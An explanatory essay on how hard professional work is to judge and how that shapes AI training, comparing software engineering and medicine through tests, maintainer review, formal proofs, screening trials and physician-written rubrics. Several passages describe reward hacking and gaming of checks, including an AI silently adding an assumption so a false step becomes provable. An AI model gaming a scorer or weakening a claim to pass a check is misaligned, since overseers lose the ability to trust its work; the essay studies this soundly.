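# Professions whose work is hard to judge, and how AI is trained to do it

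## What makes professional work hard to judge

Verifiability is how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone can judge the quality of a piece of work. It varies widely between professions and between tasks within a profession. A programmer can run automatic tests on new code and learn within minutes whether it does what the tests require. A lawyer who advises a client to settle never finds out how a trial would have ended. A counsellor may see a client improve over three months without knowing whether the client would have improved anyway. Regulators and courts have long dealt with such differences through licensing and malpractice suits. The differences now also matter to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), because one of the main ways to train a language model depends on scoring its attempts.

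In *Verifiability* (November 2025), the AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argued that traditional software automates what people can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. A task suits automation by neural networks if a model can start it afresh, attempt it many times, and be rewarded automatically for each attempt. Otherwise, the ability has to come from generalisation, where training on other tasks happens to carry over, or from "weaker means like imitation". Karpathy expected AI to advance fast in mathematics and code, and to lag in creative or strategic work.

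So the claim is about how AI acquires a professional skill, as well as how quickly. Testing it on real professions requires a finer measure than a yes-or-no judgment of whether the work is verifiable.

### Five tests

Five properties of a task do most of the work:

1. Agreement: whether qualified people who judge the same work separately reach the same verdict.
2. Delay: how long the outcome takes to appear.
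3. Luck: how much chance lies between the quality of the work and the outcome.
4. Cost: what one check costs, compared with doing the work.
5. Repetition: whether anyone can attempt the same case again from the same starting point.

None of these is new. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers each arrived at part of the list, mostly while worrying about something else.

In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, the economists Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the idea of a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Shoppers can inspect a coat before paying and judge a wine by drinking it, but neither inspection nor use will tell them whether their car needed new brakes. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of new brake shoes, which work just as well if the mechanic replaced the old ones too early. A patient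 who loses a healthy appendix also feels fine afterwards. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the work was bad either, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though the dentist correctly found it in perfect condition at the last check-up.

Chiu and Karni (2020) write in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that customers can typically tell whether a service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. They don't know how the same car would have performed with its old brakes, or how the same patient would have done without the operation. That is why repetition belongs on the list. Cost belongs there because the usual remedy, a second opinion, means paying for a second diagnosis, which in medicine sometimes requires another invasive procedure.

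There is some evidence that clients' ignorance harms them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier, or warier of surgery, so that gap is only suggestive. Chiu and Karni describe stronger evidence from a field experiment with taxis in Athens, where drivers took passengers who appeared not to know the best route on significantly longer detours.

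Economists also use the word "verifiable" in a narrower sense, for facts that a court can later establish. A contract can depend only on such facts. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example that a person can insure against rain but not against feeling discouraged. The essay suggests that a fact is verifiable in this sense when many separate sources, asked the same question, confidently give the same answer. It also notes a weakness in this test, which is that people sometimes agree because they have coordinated or because someone punishes dissent.

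Agreement among experts therefore makes a check usable, but not necessarily correct. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports correlations between experts' judgements (1 means they rise and fall in perfect step) of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The higher figures don't show that economic models are more accurate than medical diagnoses, because economists who share data and methods tend to agree even when they are wrong.

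### When experience produces skill

Psychologists have approached the same problem by asking when to trust a professional's intuition. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, complained that researchers had studied experts but neglected the tasks they performed. Those who looked at clinical psychologists found poor judgement, those who looked at physicists found good judgement, and each group generalised from its own results. The review lists occupations in which experts did well, including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. It lists others in which they did poorly, including stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Physicians, nurses and auditors appear on both lists.

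Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explained the split in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They came from opposing camps, as Klein had studied fire commanders who chose well under pressure and Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgement. They agreed that skilled intuition needs two conditions: an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could pick out infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not say how.

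Kahneman's early job met neither condition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training, and felt that he understood each one and could predict how well they would do. Statistics from the training school then showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt certain about his assessments after seeing these results, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that a professional's confidence is not a reliable sign that their judgement is valid.

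Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. One example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

Some occupations appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. An auditor, for example, may be expert on accounts receivable but much weaker at detecting signs of fraud. The five tests therefore apply to tasks rather than to whole professions, and a judgment about a whole profession, such as "law is unverifiable", will usually be wrong about part of it.

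Expert opinion is an uncertain standard where people are most tempted to use it. Kahneman and Klein summarise a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgements with those of mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8. They warn against reading this as proof that the professionals were incompetent. Most of the tasks were noisy, and the rules were often wrong too. Much of a rule's advantage is that it treats the same evidence the same way every time.

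### Verifier's law

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed the best-known version of the idea for machine learning in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Under his "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by degree as well as passed or failed.

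Wei's conditions overlap heavily with the psychologists', although Wei was writing about neural networks. Both include agreement and low noise, and Wei's speed condition corresponds to rapid feedback. Ranking by degree has no counterpart in the psychologists' list. It matters because a bare pass or fail can leave a learner without any sign of how to improve. Anyone can check a proposed factorisation of a large number by multiplying, for example, but a failed guess gives no hint of how to improve the next one. Whether a score gives such hints depends partly on its design, and Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples produces a graded score.

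Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed, and that most of these were easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers pick benchmarks they can score, as Wei himself remarks, so the benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed.

People can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance. A competition problem in mathematics is slow to mark until someone writes an answer key, which makes marking trivial. Reading a program for errors is tedious, but once somebody has written good test cases, a machine can check any number of attempted solutions. In both cases, an expert does the work once, and it can be used to check every later attempt. Much of the effort to train AI for medicine and law goes into doing the same for tasks that have no answer key.

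Karpathy has since qualified the original claim. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), a digest of his talk that he had a language model write and then read and posted himself, treats capability as roughly the product of verifiability, the attention developers give a task in training, the available data and the task's economic value. For example, GPT-4 played chess better than its predecessor, perhaps because OpenAI had put far more chess into the training data. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a commentary on the talk, attributes to him the view that everything can eventually be automated and that verifiability mainly sets the order. The qualification makes the claim harder to test, because if AI is weak at some part of management, the reason may be that nobody can score the work or that no developer has tried very hard.

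### How many cases it takes to see skill through luck

Trained people badly underestimate how much data they need to rule out luck. Kahneman and Klein recall a 1969 study in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various experiments needed. Relying on intuition, these experts chose poor sample sizes and ignored rules they certainly knew.

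Take two practitioners, one whose work succeeds in 60% of cases and one who succeeds in 65%. An observer wants to tell them apart from their records. By the usual convention the observer accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference between two people who are in fact equally good (5% significance), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real gap (80% power). The number of cases needed from each practitioner is then

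$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\,\big[0.60\times0.40+0.65\times0.35\big]}{(0.65-0.60)^2}=\frac{7.85\times0.4675}{0.0025}\approx 1{,}470$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two error rates. The term in square brackets measures how much each record varies by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the practitioners, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

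Two practitioners who each see 100 cases a year need almost 15 years to accumulate 1,470 cases each. By then both will have changed their methods, and probably their skill. A single year's records are close to useless for comparing them, because the difference between their recorded success rates has a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, which is larger than the 5-point gap being measured. The worse practitioner will finish the year ahead about one time in five, and a formal test on the year's data would detect the gap only about 11% of the time. These figures assume that the two see equally difficult cases. If the better one attracts harder cases, as good specialists often do, the raw records may never show the difference.

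Large gaps in success rates are easier to detect. About 80 cases each are enough to distinguish a practitioner with a 60% success rate from one with an 80% rate. Experience and league tables can therefore expose dangerously bad practitioners, but they are almost no help in telling a good practitioner from a slightly better one.

People can learn a skill even when luck affects the results. Kahneman and Klein count poker among the environments where people can acquire real skill, because good play reliably improves the odds and players see many hands. Learning is harder when outcomes are also delayed and nobody can replay the cases. An AI model that could attempt 1,470 cases in an afternoon and learn the outcome of each could easily detect a 5-point gap. In most professions, the cases are available but the outcomes are missing or years away. Some environments have no usable regularity, so no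 number of cases would help. Kahneman and Klein give the long-run prediction of political events and of individual share prices as examples.

### Two ways to train a language model

A missing outcome matters so much to AI because of how developers build language models. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. That text includes court opinions and medical textbooks, along with a great deal of bad advice. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce a much smaller set of selected answers, often written by experts. Both stages are imitation learning, because the model learns to reproduce what people wrote, whether or not it was any good. In the final stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring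 ones more likely. Developers put a rapidly growing share of their computing power into RL during 2025.

Write $x$ for a case, $y^{*}$ for the expert's answer to it, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with internal settings $\theta$ gives the answer $y$. Imitation looks for the settings that make the expert's answers as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{*})}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x)\big]$$

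RL looks for the settings that give the model's own answers the highest expected score, where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Imitation, the first formula, uses no score, but it needs a stock of answers worth copying, which most professions have in their files. RL, the second formula, uses no expert answers, but it needs a scorer that can handle answers nobody has written before and is practical to run on a huge number of attempts. It also needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, since the model learns nothing from a batch of attempts that all receive the same score.

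Suppose three in four experts prescribe drug A for a certain kind of patient, but drug B is better. A model that imitates the experts perfectly will recommend A 75% of the time. A model trained by RL with an accurate scorer will always recommend B. If the scorer shares the majority's mistake, the model will always recommend A, which is worse than imitation. RL can make a model better than the experts, but it can just as efficiently magnify a fault in the scoring. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without improving the work the score is meant to measure.

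A model that imitates an expert can still be more accurate than the expert. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality-test profiles. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements, then tested both on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because they applied each clinician's way of judging consistently. But copying cannot remove an error that all the experts make.

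In programming and mathematics, the score can come from a mechanical check, such as a test suite or a match with a known answer. This is called a verifiable reward. For answers without a key, developers have two main substitutes. They can train a second model, called a reward model, on people's preferences between answers, so that it can predict which answer people would prefer. Or they can use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually written by experts for one task, and have a language model, called a judge model, decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Either substitute lets RL run on work such as medical advice, so Karpathy's choice between verification and either generalisation or imitation leaves out a middle ground. The quality of the training then depends on how well the preferences or the rubric capture good work.

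### When checking is harder than doing

All of this assumes that checking work is easier than producing it, which is often true. Wei's examples include solving a sudoku and building a large website, which takes a team of engineers years, though any user can see that it works. Wei also gives examples where checking is harder. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

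Whoever commissions the work can make it easier to judge. They can ask for a program that is simple enough to check, or a legal argument with every step and citation laid out, and send back anything obscure. A particular fault is also usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. A security hole may escape reviewers for years but take ten minutes to understand when a colleague explains it.

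A fault is often easy to confirm once someone has found it, but much professional work consists in assuring a client that there are none. Confirming that a case cited in a legal brief exists takes a minute, but to confirm that the brief omits no important case, a second lawyer has to redo much of the research. Similarly, to confirm that a scan is clear, a second radiologist has to examine it again. Checking is harder still if the person doing the work has a motive to hide a flaw, because they can hide it in one place while the checker has to search everywhere. Reinforcement learning (RL) can produce a similar effect without any motive, because it rewards whatever passes the check, and the flaws that remain tend to be the ones the checker misses.

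Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. In many of these methods, one model does the work, another looks for faults in it, and a person only has to check the faults it reports. When it reports none, the person has to decide whether the work is sound or the second model missed a fault.

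## Software engineering as the comparison case

Programmers made their work easy to check long before anyone wanted to train AI on it. Most serious software projects have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the main program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Programmers run it after each change to see whether they broke anything.

A test suite does well on agreement, delay, luck, cost and repetition. It normally gives everyone who runs it the same result, often within seconds and at almost no cost. A computer can restore the code to its earlier state and let a model attempt the same repair thousands of times. Anyone can read a pass or a fail, though an expert had to write the tests.

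### One training step on a bug fix

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses tests to score AI models on 500 real problems from open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model receives the original description of a problem and the code from before the repair, then writes a change. The change should pass both the "fail-to-pass" tests, which failed because of the bug, and the "pass-to-pass" tests, which already succeeded before the change.

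RL can use the same set-up. For example, suppose a small function should return the last $n$ items of a list. Its author wrote `items[-n:]`, which in Python means "start $n$ places from the end and take everything from there". This works when $n$ is 2. But when $n$ is 0, Python starts at position 0, the beginning of the list, so the function returns the whole list instead of an empty one.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a repair, each on a fresh copy of the code:

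- Three attempts change something irrelevant and leave the bug in place.
- Three compute the starting position as the length of the list minus $n$. This fixes the bug but creates another: a request for the last five items of a three-item list now starts at position −2 and returns only two items.
- Two treat zero as a special case and work for every list.

The fail-to-pass test calls the function with $n=0$, and a pass-to-pass test requests five items from a list of three. Only the last two attempts pass both, so they score 1 and the other six score 0. A common form of RL compares each score with the average for the group, here 0.25, and adjusts the model's settings $\theta$:

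$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\frac{\alpha}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $y_i$, $\bar r$ is the average score, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction to move the settings to make that attempt more likely. The two correct attempts get a weight of +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. After the step, the model is slightly more likely to write repairs like the two that worked.

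Now suppose nobody had written the test with the three-item list. Five attempts would score 1, the average would rise to 0.625, and each of the five would get a weight of +0.375. Three of those five contain the new bug, so training would encourage each faulty repair as strongly as each correct one.

### What the tests miss

Even a test suite that catches every bug leaves out much of what programmers want from code, which other people will have to read and change, perhaps for years. Open-source projects therefore have maintainers, who review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project.

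METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards in *Research Update* (2025). It used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which the projects' own developers had completed in 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the human developer's solution online. The agent's changes passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of the changes and judged that none could be merged without further work.

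Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests for the code they added, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three broke the project's formatting or typing rules. Two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that passed, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole job. The sample is small, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects set very high standards.

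METR (2026) then had four maintainers, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, review 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged long ago, and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them passed the automatic tests. Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up, since the maintainers reviewed old problems without their usual automatic tools. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the disagreements were over finishing touches. Still, one would expect this kind of disagreement from experts in much softer fields.

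To allow for it, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. On this scale, merge rates averaged 24 points below test scores. The maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. The comparison favored the models in one respect, because METR had asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and all four of the passing changes from 2025 lacked them.

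In another respect the test was harsh on the models, because they had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise after a review. METR suspects that better instructions would have fixed many of the faults, and doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

If developers train models mainly on tests, we would expect a gap between test results and reviews. But models also improved at what reviewers judge. Most of the progress from Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't score. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when it counted only models that were state of the art at release.

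### Newer evidence

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old, and the evidence on later models is less direct. One approach is to track what happens to AI-written code after a project accepts it. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged changes from five coding agents and 5,044 human changes from the same projects over the same period. The odds that a change needed a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. For example, if 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agents themselves wrote most of the fixes. The comparison is imperfect because people may give agents different kinds of work or look harder for faults in their code.

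Reviewers have also started to treat a passed test as weaker evidence when AI wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change. They relied less on test coverage. About 55% considered their own reasoning through the critical cases sufficient to approve an AI-written change, against 29% for human changes. A plausible explanation is that passing tests used to be a sign that the person who wrote the code understood it, whereas a model trained to pass tests may not understand the code it writes.

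The most recent accounts from maintainers are mixed. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined AI-written pull requests that maintainers had labelled as worthless. These peaked in May 2026. Maintainers usually closed them within three days and mostly gave no reason. When they did, the reasons ranged from code that would not build to a feeling that it looked like AI. Since the sample contains only changes that maintainers disliked, it can't show how good AI-written code is in general. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, is more encouraging. He estimates that AI plays a part in about 80% of the changes people send to his project, and says that over the past year its fixes went from plainly wrong or lazy to roughly right. This is one maintainer's impression of one project, but it covers the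 current models.

### Paying for a better check

A developer who is unhappy with the available checks can pay for better ones. In June 2026 Cognition, which makes coding agents, published FrontierCode, a benchmark that scores whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building the tasks, and wrote a rubric for each task in their own project. That is at least 800 hours of work by people with little time to spare, and each rubric still reflects one maintainer's standards.

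For questions with a definite answer, programmers can go beyond testing and use mathematical proof. A test shows that a program works on one input. Even a program that reads just eight bytes of data has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible inputs, which would take almost 600 years to try at a billion per second. Formal verification proves that a program has a stated property for every input, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

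Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for nearly everyone. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) cites the classic example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of code. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Kleppmann argued that language models would make verification cheaper, because it does no harm if a model makes up an invalid proof. The checker rejects it, and the model tries again.

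Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries, the shared components that programmers use to build larger programs. The project started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which runs such libraries on random inputs and watches for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into statements about all inputs, which Claude then had to prove.

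EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the claim that, at 239 points where a test feeds data into a library, the compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The project took a few weeks. A Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, far more than any person could read. It also says Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading a common file format.

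The comparison with seL4 makes the new project look somewhat more impressive than it is. The seL4 team proved that their code does exactly what its specification requires, and they first had to write that specification. Anthropic and Theorem proved a weaker property, mainly that the code doesn't crash. Almost no program is supposed to crash, so nobody had to work out what each library was for, and earlier engineers had already chosen where to test it. A library that returns wrong answers without crashing could still satisfy the proof, unless one of the existing tests checks the answers.

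The proofs also apply to a mathematical model of a computer, which has one type of processor, RISC-V, and runs one thread of instructions at a time. OpenNET lists faulty hardware among the risks the proofs don't cover. Some of these limits will probably ease. Eight days later, the security company Zellic published a proof for a complete program on x86, a far more common type of processor. Leip (2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*) believes this proof is the first of its kind.

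### Stating the right property

Even when proofs become easier to produce, someone still has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof checker cannot check whether the formal model matches the real program, or whether the property is the one people wanted. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the job being difficult, but their examples are persuasive.

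In one case, researchers gave an AI system a false step in arithmetic: if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$. (The right answer is 45.) The system translated the step into formal language and, without comment, declared $x$ to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x=5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In the same way, a proof that a program handles every order correctly is worthless if its definition of an order excludes every real order.

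In another example, researchers asked Claude to write a formal model of part of etcd, a widely used database. The result passed every check, but it was essentially the published algorithm that etcd's programmers had started from and reflected little of their actual code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program. Reinforcement learning could make this worse, since weakening the claim is often the easiest way to get a proof accepted. Anthropic and Theorem avoided part of the problem by working directly on the compiled code, but people still have to trust the two companies' model of the machine that runs it.

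In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that programmers should name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "verified". He compares a program's database to a car's engine and its user interface to the seat. Engineers can specify what an engine must do, but there is no formula for a good seat. Machines can thus check part of software engineering, but people have to judge the rest, including what the machines should check. Medicine and law also have checkable parts, but they are harder to find.

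## How the quality of medical work is judged

Different parts of a doctor's work need different checks. A biopsy, the later course of an illness or an autopsy can confirm a diagnosis. To learn whether a treatment works, researchers have to compare many patients who received it with many who did not. The only check on advice and conversation, which fill much of a working day, is usually another clinician's opinion.

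### Confirming a diagnosis

A biopsy is the closest thing in medicine to a software test, but its result is still one expert's judgement. A pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope and reports whether it contains cancer. The report is most reliable when the disease is obvious. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had reported on six months earlier. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of early cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, and only 53% of cases of atypia, where the cells look abnormal but are not cancer.

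Agreement between pathologists is lower still. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites figures of 75.3% for breast biopsies overall and 48% for atypia. In a small eye-tracking study, *Pupil diameter changes reflect difficulty and diagnostic accuracy during medical image interpretation*, senior pathologists matched an expert panel's diagnosis 70% of the time and trainees 55%.

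Other specialties have similar trouble. Borgohain and Mariathas cite disagreement rates of roughly 30 to 40% among radiologists. For psychiatrists, they give a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two people agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 when they do no better than chance and 1 when they always agree. Clinicians diagnosing major depression reached a kappa of only 0.28, although they used a structured list of symptoms.

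An autopsy is a more thorough check, but it comes too late to help the patient and is now rare. According to *The autopsy is not dead*, American hospitals once autopsied 40 to 60% of patients who died and now autopsy fewer than 5%. It cites a study covering three decades in which 10% of autopsies revealed a major missed diagnosis that might have changed the treatment and prolonged the patient's life. At one South African centre, *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (2026) found major discrepancies in 19.1% of cases, and most of those discrepancies were of this kind. Doctors may be more likely to request an autopsy when a death puzzles them, so the error rate among all deaths is probably lower.

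Doctors rarely learn that they have made such errors. If 40 of a hospital doctor's patients died each year, 5% of them were autopsied, and 10% of the autopsies revealed a serious missed diagnosis, the doctor would learn of one such mistake about every five years.

### What it costs to wait for the outcome

For breast screening, the later course of the illness offers a better check, and a large Swedish trial shows how much this check requires. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system decided whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

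Researchers can't count the cancers that screening missed until those cancers show up, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The researchers used this count to calculate the share of all known cancers that screening had found, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The difference was statistically significant, and false alarms were equally common in both groups.

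Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That was enough to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, which was the trial's main purpose. But to detect a real 12% difference reliably, the researchers would have needed about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as they had, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for two practitioners.

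The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while about 82 and 93, respectively, turned up later. The AI group therefore had about 80 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards, although randomisation should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers. Chance could explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers were also probably growing so slowly that they would have surfaced only years later, or never. Finding them counts towards the 80.5% whether or not it helped the woman.

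This unusually good trial still took nearly five years from the first participant to publication. Its result also could not serve as a reward in RL, which needs a score for each attempt. The 12% describes the screening of some 53,000 women as a group and can't be used to tell which readings were good. Individual outcomes would not help much either, because over 99% of the women had no known cancer. A careless reading would usually lead to the same result as a careful one, and a model that called every mammogram clear would almost always be right.

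The follow-up records are more useful as an answer key, because once researchers know which women developed cancer, they can test any number of models on the old images. But if a model spots a slow-growing tumour that no doctor has found yet, researchers relying on the records will count it as a false alarm.

### When the outcome depends on the treatment

Old records are much less help in judging treatment than in judging diagnosis. A tumour is in the image whatever the model concludes, but a patient's recovery may depend on which drug the doctor chose. If a patient took drug A and recovered, and a model recommends drug B, nobody knows how the patient would have done on B.

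Developers have mostly avoided the problem by relying on what experts have written. In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) examined the training data of general-purpose medical models. The large models learn from publications, guidelines and question-and-answer sets, and some also learn from real patients' notes and scans. Only a few much smaller models, which learn solely from health records, were trained on treatments paired with what later happened to the patients. Doctors, by contrast, spend years of residency watching the results of treatment.

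Kaul and Khurshid compare this with medicine before the 1990s, when too many decisions rested on individual experts' opinions and too many trials measured substitutes, such as the level of a chemical in the blood, instead of deaths prevented. They argue that developers who treat expert opinion as the truth will find it hard to build, or even recognise, a model that surpasses the experts. They recommend training and testing on real outcomes from trials and patient databases.

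Databases of medical records are hard to use for judging treatments. Doctors tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a good drug can look harmful in the records. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but they cover only a fraction of the choices that doctors make.

### Grading an open-ended answer

Most health questions people ask a chatbot will never have a biopsy or a trial to settle them, so developers ask physicians what a good answer should contain. The best-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in May 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, an average of about ten per conversation.

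Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. If a parent asks about a two-month-old with a fever, the rubric might give 10 points for telling the parent to seek care at once, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for explaining how to keep the baby hydrated, and deduct 8 for recommending aspirin. An answer that urges immediate care, explains hydration and recommends aspirin earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 of a possible 20 points, or 35%. A judge model, GPT-4.1 in the original version, checks whether the answer meets each criterion.

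The method depends on whether physicians would agree with those decisions. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 such decisions by 186 physicians. In nearly every case, two physicians had judged the same answer against the same criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, two people marking criteria at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. That puts kappa at roughly 0.36, only slightly above the figure for diagnosing depression.

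The judge model, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. On a scale that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, where 1 is perfect, agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the topic. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 against the physicians' verdicts, so it is a reasonable substitute for one more physician, with the same limits.

These figures suggest that when one physician marked a criterion as met, a second would have marked it as not met about 15% of the time (half of 22.5%, divided by 77%). An answer that satisfied one physician on every criterion would therefore satisfy another on only about 85% of them, which is a rough ceiling on scores. The ceiling is probably higher for excellent answers, because physicians mostly disagreed about borderline ones. Still, if two models both score above 85%, a gap of a few points between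 them may only show which one better suits the judge's taste.

The ceiling could also be lower, because the analysis covers only 34 criteria that physicians had settled by consensus. Nobody has comparable figures for the thousands of other criteria, which may well be more contentious.

Clearer and more complete questions would reduce some of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, but in 13.4% when it was clear and only the medicine was uncertain, almost exactly the rate when nothing was uncertain. So physicians can agree on how to respond when the medicine is uncertain, as long as they know what the patient is asking. But missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

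### Newer benchmarks and scores

Agreement figures for HealthBench's successors can mislead. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, reports that pairs of physicians reviewing its criteria agreed 93.7% of the time, but that their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was near zero. A colleague had already selected and edited the criteria, and each reviewer approved about 97% of them. Two people who approved 97% at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Its developers therefore take the figure as a sign that the criteria were good, not as evidence that physicians judge alike.

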